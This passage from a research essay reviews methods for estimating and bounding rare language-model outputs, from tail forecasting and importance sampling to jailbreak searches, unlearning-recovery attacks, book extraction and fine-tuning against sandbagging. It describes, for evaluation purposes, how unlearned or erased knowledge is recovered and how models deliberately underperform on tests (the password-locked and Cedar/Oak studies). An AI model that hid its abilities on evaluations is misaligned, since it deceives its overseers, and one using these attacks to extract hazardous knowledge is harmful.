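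Butler and Finelli also examined a shortcut called a *reliability growth model*. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and test again, then extend the curve of falling failure rates to predict the rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and found that it would reach the required level, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, after 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This calculation favors the method by assuming that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

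*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini saw the same limit in 1993. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood writes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

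Language models are easier to test in one respect, because many copies can run at once and a test can run much faster than real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would drop to 16 days. A popular chatbot, at the other extreme, receives billions of inputs a day. Its developer could perhaps generate three billion test replies, but checking them at a minute each would take one person about 5,700 years. Software therefore has to do most of the checking, and its mistakes affect the bound.

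### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A clean test throws away a lot of information. Two prompts may both fail to get the output on one attempt, though the first would get it once in a thousand attempts and the second once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance a prompt's *elicitation probability*. They use the highest values in a small test to forecast the highest values in a much larger deployment:

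1. Draw between 100 and 1,000 test prompts and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

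The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the far tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

Suppose, for illustration, that the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase in prompts. If it keeps halving at that rate, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 10⁻² and the riskiest of 100,000 will have 10⁻¹. Running each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly not have produced the output, yet the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 prompts will include one that produces it a tenth of the time.

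Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. They tested 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But some misses were so large that the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, corresponds to a factor of about 50.

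Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling, but a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per prompt and looked for a telling keyword anywhere in the reply. The forecasts were more accurate in that experiment, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

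The forecast depends on the tail continuing along the line suggested by the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose one user in 50,000 writes in an unusual format that the safety training never covered. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably include none in that format, so its ten highest scores won't reflect the risk. The method also assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues exclude attackers who adapt to the model's replies. They think the method could extend to billions of prompts with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since they checked it over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand prompts to a billion spans six.

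Two later papers address parts of this problem. Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with an estimate of the chance of *any* harmful reply. They then used 30% of their reworded requests to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts fitted well. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the second set was little more than twice the size of the first and contained rewordings of the same requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that its risk scores follow the forecast more closely. The training splits each set of tasks at random into a small part for fitting and a large part that stands in for deployment, so it does not prepare the forecast for new kinds of task.

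### Making a rare output common, then correcting for it

Another way past plain sampling is to change the odds on purpose. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws from an altered distribution q, in which the output is common, and gives each hit a weight to undo the change:

P(output) = average over samples x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x gives the output, otherwise 0]

Suppose a model produces a certain output once in a million runs, and a tester alters the model's distribution so that the output appears once in ten. The output is now 100,000 times more likely than it was originally, so the tester counts each occurrence as 1/100,000. In 1,000 runs the output will appear about 100 times. Adding up the weighted occurrences and dividing by 1,000 gives about one in a million, the correct original probability. Sampling from the original distribution would take several million runs to get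 close to that figure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared random sampling with an approach that doesn't need the output to appear in any sample. They used very small language models, of one, two and four layers, and fed them random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code fragments and Spanish words. They wanted to estimate how often a particular token would get the highest score as the next token. They first ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of string to measure the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method got only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once under random sampling.

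The first importance sampler shifted each token position separately towards tokens that raised the target's score. The second changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured high-scoring strings, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

The alternative is *activation extrapolation*. In its main version, the tester runs the model on random strings and records the activations just before the final scores. The tester then splits each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,536 runs can therefore provide more than four billion artificial sets of activations. The estimate is the share of these sets in which the target token would have the highest score.

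Both importance samplers beat activation extrapolation, which beat a simple bell-curve estimate that was barely better than a constant guess. The ranking varied somewhat with the kind of string. However, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, and somebody estimating an unknown rare output would not have those probabilities.

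Importance sampling relies on the altered distribution covering all the important ways the output can arise. If it misses one, the estimate will usually be too low, and the tester will get no warning. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen result, so an importance sampler would give an estimate of zero. Yet treating the function as random gives an easy estimate of the probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Activation extrapolation could in principle handle such cases because it does not have to find a working input. But it assumes that the two parts of the activations are independent, which they may not be even if they are uncorrelated. If a mechanism in the model brings the two parts together only in rare circumstances, combining them artificially will give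 the wrong answer.

Angell and colleagues have since applied importance sampling to whole replies from ordinary chat models. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the same model. To make it, they calculate the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it runs. To keep the unsafe version close to the original, they can mix the two models' token probabilities or switch to the original after the first few tokens. The weighted estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

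Some of the reported estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The plain-sampling check used 10,000 replies per request, so it cannot confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. The smallest estimates depend entirely on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that uses only prompts and replies to estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. Eshra and colleagues used it to estimate how often random prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce a reply of 20,000 tokens. The top tenth of the first 1,000 prompts led to replies of at least 878 tokens. They made small changes to those prompts, keeping only changes that left the reply above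 878 tokens, and the top tenth of the new set reached 1,719. Another round reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of prompts reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

The whole procedure took 3,700 runs. Plain sampling would have found roughly one such reply in that many runs. The procedure works because length varies by degree, so a prompt that produces a fairly long reply is a useful step towards one that produces a very long one. There are no such steps when a model gives out the wrong address, because an address with one wrong digit may be no closer to the right one.

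RareTrap also shows how much the estimated probability of an output depends on the distribution of prompts. Its prompts are strings of 40 tokens that a second, small model helps to generate. Changing only this small model shifted the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated chance of a highly repetitive reply was 5.0% with one small model and 0.09% with another. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading any of these figures as rates in real use.

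Work on such methods has grown quickly in 2026. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) present general tools for estimating the probability of rare outputs and studying what they look like. They argue that, because of the scale of use, events that developers never observed will become common.

### Estimating what has not turned up yet

All of these methods require the tester to know what to look for. The *Good–Turing estimate* covers outcomes nobody has listed in advance. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised it for codebreaking during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953 in terms of animal species. If a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the collection, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 50/1,000, or 5%.

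If we set aside one butterfly at random and treat it as the next catch, its species is new to the rest of the collection exactly when it appears only once in the whole sample. This is why the share of the sample that appears exactly once is used to estimate the *missing mass*, the total probability of everything still unseen.

The guarantees are loose when the missing mass is small. According to one bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that the missing mass exceeds its average value by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n) for n samples. With 3,000 samples, this bound falls to 5% when ε is about 3 percentage points. The rule of three gives a bound of 0.1% for the same number of samples, but it applies to one output that the tester specified beforehand.

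Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a related estimate to study how much language models know beyond what they have shown. In their method, KnowSum, they ask a model the same question many times, discard false answers, group different names for the same thing, count how often each item appears and estimate how many new items further questioning would reveal. For mathematical theorems, they asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems and checked the names against sources such as Wikipedia. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear in 100 times as many answers. A wider count also included lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items.

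| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total | Theorems and similar items named | Estimated total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 974 | 2,410 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 1,266 | 1,703 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 2,289 | 2,645 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 162 | 203 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 122 | 478 |

GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o has the higher estimated total because relatively more of its theorems appeared only a few times. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although seven of the nine models exceeded 50% on theorems alone.

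The wider count includes every theorem, so its total can't be smaller than the number of theorems. In the last two rows of the table, however, the estimated wider total is smaller for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini. The same thing happened with Mistral 7B in a parallel study of diseases, where the estimate was 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 for all human diseases.

Such contradictions are unsurprising when extrapolating this far. For a second sample the same size as the first, the basic formula predicts n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − … new items, where n₁ is the number of items seen once, n₂ the number seen twice, and so on. For a sample 100 times as large, the terms become enormous, so Li and colleagues use a smoothed version to shrink them. Even then, with the setting that suited most of their models, each item seen once adds about 8 to the estimate, each seen twice subtracts about 26, and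 each seen three times adds about 52. Small chance differences in the counts can therefore change the estimate a lot. Li and colleagues also hid part of their data and predicted it accurately from the rest, but the hidden part was at most three times as large as the part they used.

The estimate also assumes that all the answers come from one fixed distribution, and it covers only what repeated sampling from that distribution would eventually produce. Clearer instructions and a higher temperature raised both the number of theorems that models named and the estimated totals. A model might state an obscure theorem perfectly when asked for it by name but never include it in a list of 20, so the theorem would be missing from the counts no matter how many lists the tester requested.

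For an inability claim, the Good–Turing approach is most useful as a warning that the sample is incomplete. If many of a model's outputs have appeared only once, the sample is far from covering everything the model produces under those conditions. The estimate cannot identify the missing outputs, so a privacy authority would learn that further sampling would probably produce more addresses, but not whether a particular person's address would be among them.

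## Searching for an input that succeeds

Someone who wants a particular person's address from a model can write a prompt, read the reply and use it to write a better prompt. A tester can also use *adversarial search*, which means choosing inputs because they look likely to produce the output. It can quickly find prompts that random sampling would almost never hit.

The drawback is that a failed search gives no numerical bound. If 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a known distribution all fail to produce the output, the rule of three bounds how often the model produces it on that distribution. The rule doesn't apply to 3,000 failed attacks, because somebody chose them by guessing what might work. The strength of that evidence depends on s, which here is the chance that this search would have found a working input if one existed.

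### People, programs and gradients

In *red-teaming*, people play the attacker. They need no more access than an ordinary user has, though a developer may also give them a version of the model without refusal training. People are good at inventing new kinds of attack but slow at trying variations. If they fail, the developer learns that these people did not find a working prompt in the hours they had. Their failure is much stronger evidence if they have broken similar systems before.

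A second language model can do the rewriting. It proposes variations on a prompt, the target model answers them, a judge (often another model) scores the answers, and the best prompts go into the next round. This also needs only prompts and replies, although it works better if the attacking model has access to the target's token probabilities. Partial successes must score higher than complete failures, because otherwise the search has no way to tell which prompts are getting closer. A failed search is evidence only about the sorts of prompt that the attacking model tends to write, and the judge may have overlooked partial successes among them.

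Anyone with the weights can also use the *gradient*, which shows what small change to the input would raise the probability of a chosen output fastest. Tokens can't change by small amounts, so for text the program uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps and then tests them. It can also directly adjust the numbers that the network converts tokens into, which produces inputs that nobody could type. Such a search can get stuck at a prompt that no small change improves, even though a very different prompt would work. It also usually targets one exact text, so its failure is only weak evidence that the model can't produce a paraphrase.

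If an ordinary user finds a working prompt, someone with the weights can use it too. If someone with the weights searches well and finds nothing, that is evidence that ordinary users won't find anything either. But a failed search from the chat window is very weak evidence about what someone with the weights could find.

### Knowledge that was supposed to be gone

Unlearned models are good targets for a search because someone has already tried to remove particular knowledge from them. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using multiple-choice questions about biology that could help with weapons. Guessing gets 25% of these right. Zephyr-7B, a small model, got 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after either of two methods, ELM and RMU.

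They then changed the prompts in simple ways, for example by turning the question into a conversation or a poem, translating it, or removing the technical terms. Putting unrelated text in another language before the question raised the ELM model's score to 57.3%, restoring about three-quarters of what it had lost. No other method showed a comparable recovery.

RMU and a method called TAR were both robust, but TAR's models also did worse on a test of general knowledge, so part of TAR's robustness may come from a broader loss of ability. The RMU result is also hard to interpret because only 40% of that model's replies were in the required format, and about 40% of those were correct. Jang and colleagues scored each remaining reply as a 25% guess, which lowers the overall figure to about 30%.

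All of these prompts came from a fixed list that nobody revised after seeing the replies. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that uses the replies to revise its prompts. An attacking model writes 1,500 versions of a question. A judge scores each reply for how much of the hidden answer it reveals, and the 20 best prompts become the starting points for the next round. After five rounds, the search has tried up to 4,220 prompts per question. One test used 400 questions about invented authors whose biographies a small Llama model had learned and then unlearned. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one reply revealed the answer.

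| Unlearning method | Original question | 1,000 replies, no refinement | REBEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 45.25% | 60.0% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

RMU withstood the fixed list but revealed some answers here, although the model and the knowledge were different. Part of REBEL's lead must come from being able to make four times as many attempts as the method in the middle column. The extra attempts can't explain the whole lead, because increasing the number of unrefined replies from 100 to 1,000 gained barely one percentage point for RMU and GradDiff.

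The highest figure in the paper, 93%, is harder to interpret. It comes from 100 of the multiple-choice biology questions, on a model that had got 32% right when asked normally. REBEL counts a question as recovered if any one of its rewordings makes the correct option the most probable. A model that knew nothing and guessed afresh each time would meet that standard within 16 rewordings 99% of the time. Real models don't guess afresh each time (SimNPO's score rose only from 22% to 33%), but the 93% is still not comparable with a test score of 93%. Separating recovery from luck would require running the same search on a model that had never learned the facts, which Rybak and colleagues did not do.

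The scoring has other problems. The attacking model has access to the hidden answer, so an optimised prompt may contain it. In one published example, the attack changed a question about harm to a host organism into one about the immune rejection of tumours. In another, the model had already named the right city in reply to the original question, but the judge didn't count it, which made the unlearning look more effective before the attack than it was.

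Even so, I would not dismiss the results on invented authors, where a lucky guess is much less likely than on a question with four options. The results also show that ordinary test scores are a poor guide to what a search will find. NPO and SimNPO scored similarly on standard measures of forgetting, but REBEL recovered far more from NPO than from SimNPO on the biology questions, and the reverse on the invented authors.

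### Pictures that come back from the noise

Developers of image generators sometimes use *concept erasure*, which alters the weights so that a prompt naming, say, an artist's style no longer produces that style. But the input also includes the starting noise, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can choose.

An attacker can choose the starting noise by *inversion*, which means taking a picture that contains the erased concept and running the generation process approximately backwards to find noise that leads to a similar picture. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) includes this as a standard test of erasure, in two versions. In one, the attacker inverts the picture with the erased model itself, which requires its weights. In the other, the attacker uses a substitute model with the same architecture and passes the resulting noise to the erased model.

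Two papers report that erased concepts return under such searches. *TINA+* (2026) searches for starting noise without using text, and erased models given this noise generate the concept again. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) starts from an inverted image, then adjusts the noise step by step, comparing the erased model with the original. With the adjusted noise and an ordinary prompt, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced erased concepts again after each of three erasure methods.

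Noise derived from a picture can retain information about the picture, so these successes need a control. *TINA+* provides a good one by showing that an older inversion method produces recognisable images of the target even from a network with random, untrained weights. Such a network has learned nothing about the concept, so success with that method is not evidence that an erased model retains it. The newer method is designed to avoid this problem by keeping to paths that the model would follow in normal generation.

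Whether an inability claim holds also depends on who controls the noise. Users can carry out these attacks if a company publishes the model's weights, but not if it hosts the model and picks the noise at random.

### How much of a book a model will recite

The best-known legal finding about what a model cannot output is from *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), decided that June by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, and argued among other things that Llama could reproduce text from them. Meta had trained the models further to make them less likely to recite training text. Even when Meta's expert used prompts designed to draw out that text, no Llama model produced more than 50 tokens from the authors' books.

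The plaintiffs' own expert tested the Llama model most prone to recitation and got it to reproduce 50 tokens in 60% of tests. She also testified that Llama could not reproduce "any significant percentage" of the books. The 60% measures how often she obtained a short passage, not how much of a book she could obtain. The judge concluded that Llama was "not capable of generating enough text from the plaintiffs' books to matter".

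Her evidence seems the more convincing of the two because her side would have gained from a success. The judge ruled for Meta on the training claim but stressed that the ruling affected only these thirteen authors and that they had failed to develop the right record.

A month earlier, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) had reported a seemingly opposite result in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 200 books on 14 models with published weights. They divided each book into overlapping windows of 100 tokens, starting a new window every ten characters. For each window, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and used its weights to calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least 0.1%. The *coverage* of a book is the share of its text that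 lies in at least one extractable passage.

For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of the first Harry Potter novel was about 96% at a threshold of 0.1% and 43% at a threshold of 50%. But only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the large collection of pirated books that supplied the test texts could be extracted from the same model. A random sample would have suggested that the model had memorised almost nothing, even though it had memorised nearly all of certain books.

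Cooper and colleagues used books published after the Llama models' training to check whether a good model could work out the next 50 tokens of a novel from the previous 50 alone. In the book they describe in most detail, every passage had a probability below one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also generated a near-exact copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from its first few words by searching for the most probable continuation, and the only other text they supplied was the chapter headings.

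Ahmed and colleagues then moved to commercial systems, where outsiders can't see the probabilities and filters may block the output. They first supplied only a sentence or two from the start of each book, then repeatedly asked for more. They mostly tested books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, where success was likely. As a control, they included a novel from July 2025, and the first step failed on it for all four systems.

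| | Experts in court | Published weights (2025) | Commercial systems (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Meta's Llama models | 14 models, including Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 |
| Books | The thirteen authors' | 200, some by the same authors | 13, plus one control |
| Text supplied | Prompts designed to draw out training text | 50 tokens before each passage | A sentence or two from the opening |
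| What they measured | Length of recited text, and how often 50 tokens appeared | Share of the book in passages with a probability of at least 0.1% | Share of the book in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words |
| Main result | No more than 50 tokens (Meta's expert) | 96% of Harry Potter, under 0.4% of *Sandman Slim* | 4.0% to 95.8% of Harry Potter |

For most of the books in the lawsuit, these findings agree. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, by the first-named plaintiff, Richard Kadrey, was below 0.4% on every model at every threshold Cooper and colleagues report. Most of the other plaintiffs' books they tested gave similar results. Harry Potter was not part of the case, so Llama's ability to recite it does not contradict what the court found about other books.

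The hard case is *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another plaintiff, because Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of it. This is still compatible with a limit of 50 tokens in a single output, since their method only looks for the next 50 tokens and supplies the correct text before each passage. They also tested versions of the models that simply continue a text, without the further training against recitation that persuaded the court. Anyone assembling the book this way would already need about half of its text. So the court's statement that nobody can use Llama to read the plaintiffs' books still holds in practice, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that the model doesn't contain them.

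That difference may matter in law. Cooper and colleagues argue that a model that has memorised much of a book might itself count as a copy, whether or not the text is easy to extract.

The amount of text in the prompt can also change the answer. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of preceding text to nearly 80% with 800. Further training can have a similar effect. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o is given a plot summary of another Coates book, it writes text that follows the plot without copying the book, but after fine-tuning it recites substantial passages.

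### Hours, people and money

A successful search costs money. Ahmed and colleagues spent about $120 extracting nearly all of the Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $2.44 extracting three-quarters of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cooper and colleagues point out that there are "easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". If the concern is piracy, showing that extraction costs more than a paperback may be enough to address it. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that blame should depend on effort, with the developer looking more responsible if a simple prompt produces the text and the user looking more responsible if it takes thousands of attempts.

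When testers try to get dangerous knowledge out of a model, they often report their effort in hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, looks for *universal jailbreaks*, single methods that get a model to answer a whole range of requests it should refuse. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had taken about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours to find one in another model released six months later. It also reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

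These times make it easier to interpret a later failure. If the same team searched a similar new model for ten hours and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that the model cannot produce the output, since the last success took seven hours. Seven hundred hours without success would be much stronger evidence. If a team has no record of successes, there are no earlier search times to compare with its failure.

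Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak filters show that a failed search can soon be followed by a successful one. In the first challenge, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version, which refused fewer harmless questions, to the public. 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. The total effort was similar in both challenges, but the system and the participants were different.

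Suppose we ignore such changes and treat every hour of attack as an independent draw with the same chance of success. Then 3,000 hours without a success imply, by the rule of three, a rate of at most one success per 1,000 hours. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours attacking the released system, that rate still allows 100 successes. Attackers need only one, because whoever finds a working prompt can post it online for others to use.

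Testers' failure to find a successful input therefore supports a claim about future attackers mainly when the testers had an advantage over them. The testers might have had the weights when attackers will have only a chat window, or a version of the model without refusals, or far more time than any likely attacker. It also helps if the developer can watch for attacks and repair the system, since the claim then has to hold only until the next repair. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, so its claim has to hold against every method anyone invents later.

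Without an advantage of this kind, we mostly learn what a particular search had failed to find by a particular date. In Ahmed and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 stopped reciting Harry Potter at the end of the first chapter, but they extracted more from the same model when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals. REBEL recovered 42.0%, 47.5% or 51.0% of the answers from one model, depending on how it divided its attempts between rounds. Rybak and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the attacker, far weaker than the models available by late 2026, so a search today may recover answers that it missed.

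## Training a model to do what it failed to do

Fine-tuning requires much less guessing than a prompt search, which depends on somebody finding the right words. Testers who want to know whether a model can write exploits can train it on examples of working exploits (*supervised fine-tuning*) or let it make attempts and reward the ones that work (*reinforcement learning*). Either way, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score, so the testers don't need to know which prompt would have had the same effect.

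If people at least as skilled and well funded as any likely user train a model on a task and it still fails, users with less skill, less money or no access to the weights should fail too. The trained model's score is then an upper bound on what those users will get, whereas the best score from a prompt search is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The bound may be too high, because training can teach a model something it could not do before, but an overestimate is a safe mistake for a developer trying to rule out a danger. Ineffective training is a more serious problem, because badly chosen settings can leave any model's score flat. As a control, testers need to check that the same training raises the score of a model they know has the ability.

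### What the argument requires

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the method as substituting a *bounding adversary* for an untrusted user or model. The bounding adversary is at least as dangerous as the user or model it replaces, and the developer measures what it achieves.

For users, this is a comparison of labour and skills. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each contractor is probably more skilled. But no developer can hire a team equivalent to the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps inventing better methods. The bound therefore applies only to a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change.

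A model may be *sandbagging*, which means performing below its true ability on an evaluation, either as its own strategy or because somebody trained it to. To account for this, the developer can fine-tune a copy to do as well as possible and treat the copy's score as the highest the original might reach in use. For this to work, a model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, or the training has nothing to correct. Holding back must also lower the model's reward or raise its measured error, and the training must then remove the behaviour.

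The requirement about training tasks is easy to violate by accident. In Redwood Research's example, a developer collects ten dangerous tasks and splits them at random into five for training and five for testing. One task is to collude with other AI systems, and the model sandbags only on that one. Half the time, collusion will end up among the test tasks. The model is then never trained on the task it sandbags, so its poor score on collusion is no evidence that it can't collude.

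### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

If fine-tuning gives an upper bound, it should recover at least as much as the best prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each version had undergone one of eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology. They attacked these versions with five kinds of prompt search and six kinds of *tampering*, which changes the weights or activations directly. The table gives scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and the best version from each of four methods. Guessing would score 25%.

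| Version | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Someone testing the RR version with prompts alone would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. TAR was the most resistant, but its models often had difficulty producing fluent text.

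The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues then tested an unpublished prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not been able to see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 versions, so the supposed upper bound was too low for the other five, or 8%. The original model in the first row of the table is another exception, since a prompt raised its score by five points and tampering raised it by only one.

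These counts also make the evidence look more extensive than it is, because nearly all of the 65 versions are snapshots from different stages of the same eight unlearning runs, and all of them derive from one model with 8 billion weights. Fine-tuning usually gives a higher result than prompting, but not always, so a careful tester would do both and use the higher figure.

Fine-tuning rarely takes too much data or computation to include in an evaluation. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, and they needed less computation than the best prompt searches. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta did not mention tampering in its published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone who downloads the weights can do it.

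### Recovering abilities that researchers hid

Researchers do not know an ordinary model's true level of ability, so they cannot check whether fine-tuning has reached it. They can check this with a *password-locked model*, which performs badly unless its prompt contains a password. They use the password to measure the hidden ability, then see how much of it a method recovers without the password.

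Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password, then tested whether further training could recover the hidden performance without it. The tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining faults in code and multiple-choice questions. Where the answers were long, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one subject usually recovered performance in others too, even when each subject had its own password.

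Prompting can work well in easy cases. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, built models that were harder to unlock than the earlier ones. Prompting alone still recovered the models' hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) proposes an alternative but still describes supervised fine-tuning as the most widely adopted approach.

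In those experiments, the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that information in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and chose the evaluation tasks. Two models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages while reasoning.

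A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them. The table shows the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on capture-the-flag exercises | 93% | 49% |
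| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

To win, the team had to give every sandbagger an estimate of at least 90% and every harmless model one of at most 50%. This rule may have pushed its estimates towards the extremes. By that standard, the team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After 160 hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and looking at activations, it had written that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

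The team fine-tuned Cedar repeatedly on one correct worked solution to a task, and its score on that task rose above the score it gets when given the password. The same thing happened on other tasks.

Access to training made the team's verdict on Oak worse. The team ran out of time to prepare a demonstration of a capture-the-flag exercise, so it trained Oak on other tasks, saw no improvement on capture-the-flag and wrongly decided that Oak was probably harmless. After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one correct capture-the-flag solution, and its score on those exercises rose by about 35 percentage points. Oak is a practical case of Redwood Research's collusion example. It held back on one kind of task, and training it on other tasks did not change that. Testers therefore cannot count on the easy transfer between subjects that Greenblatt and colleagues saw.

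The team also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had revealed hidden abilities in earlier studies. Here it revealed none, and most scores fell. A developer that tests a version of its model without refusals has removed one cause of poor performance, but the model may still be sandbagging.

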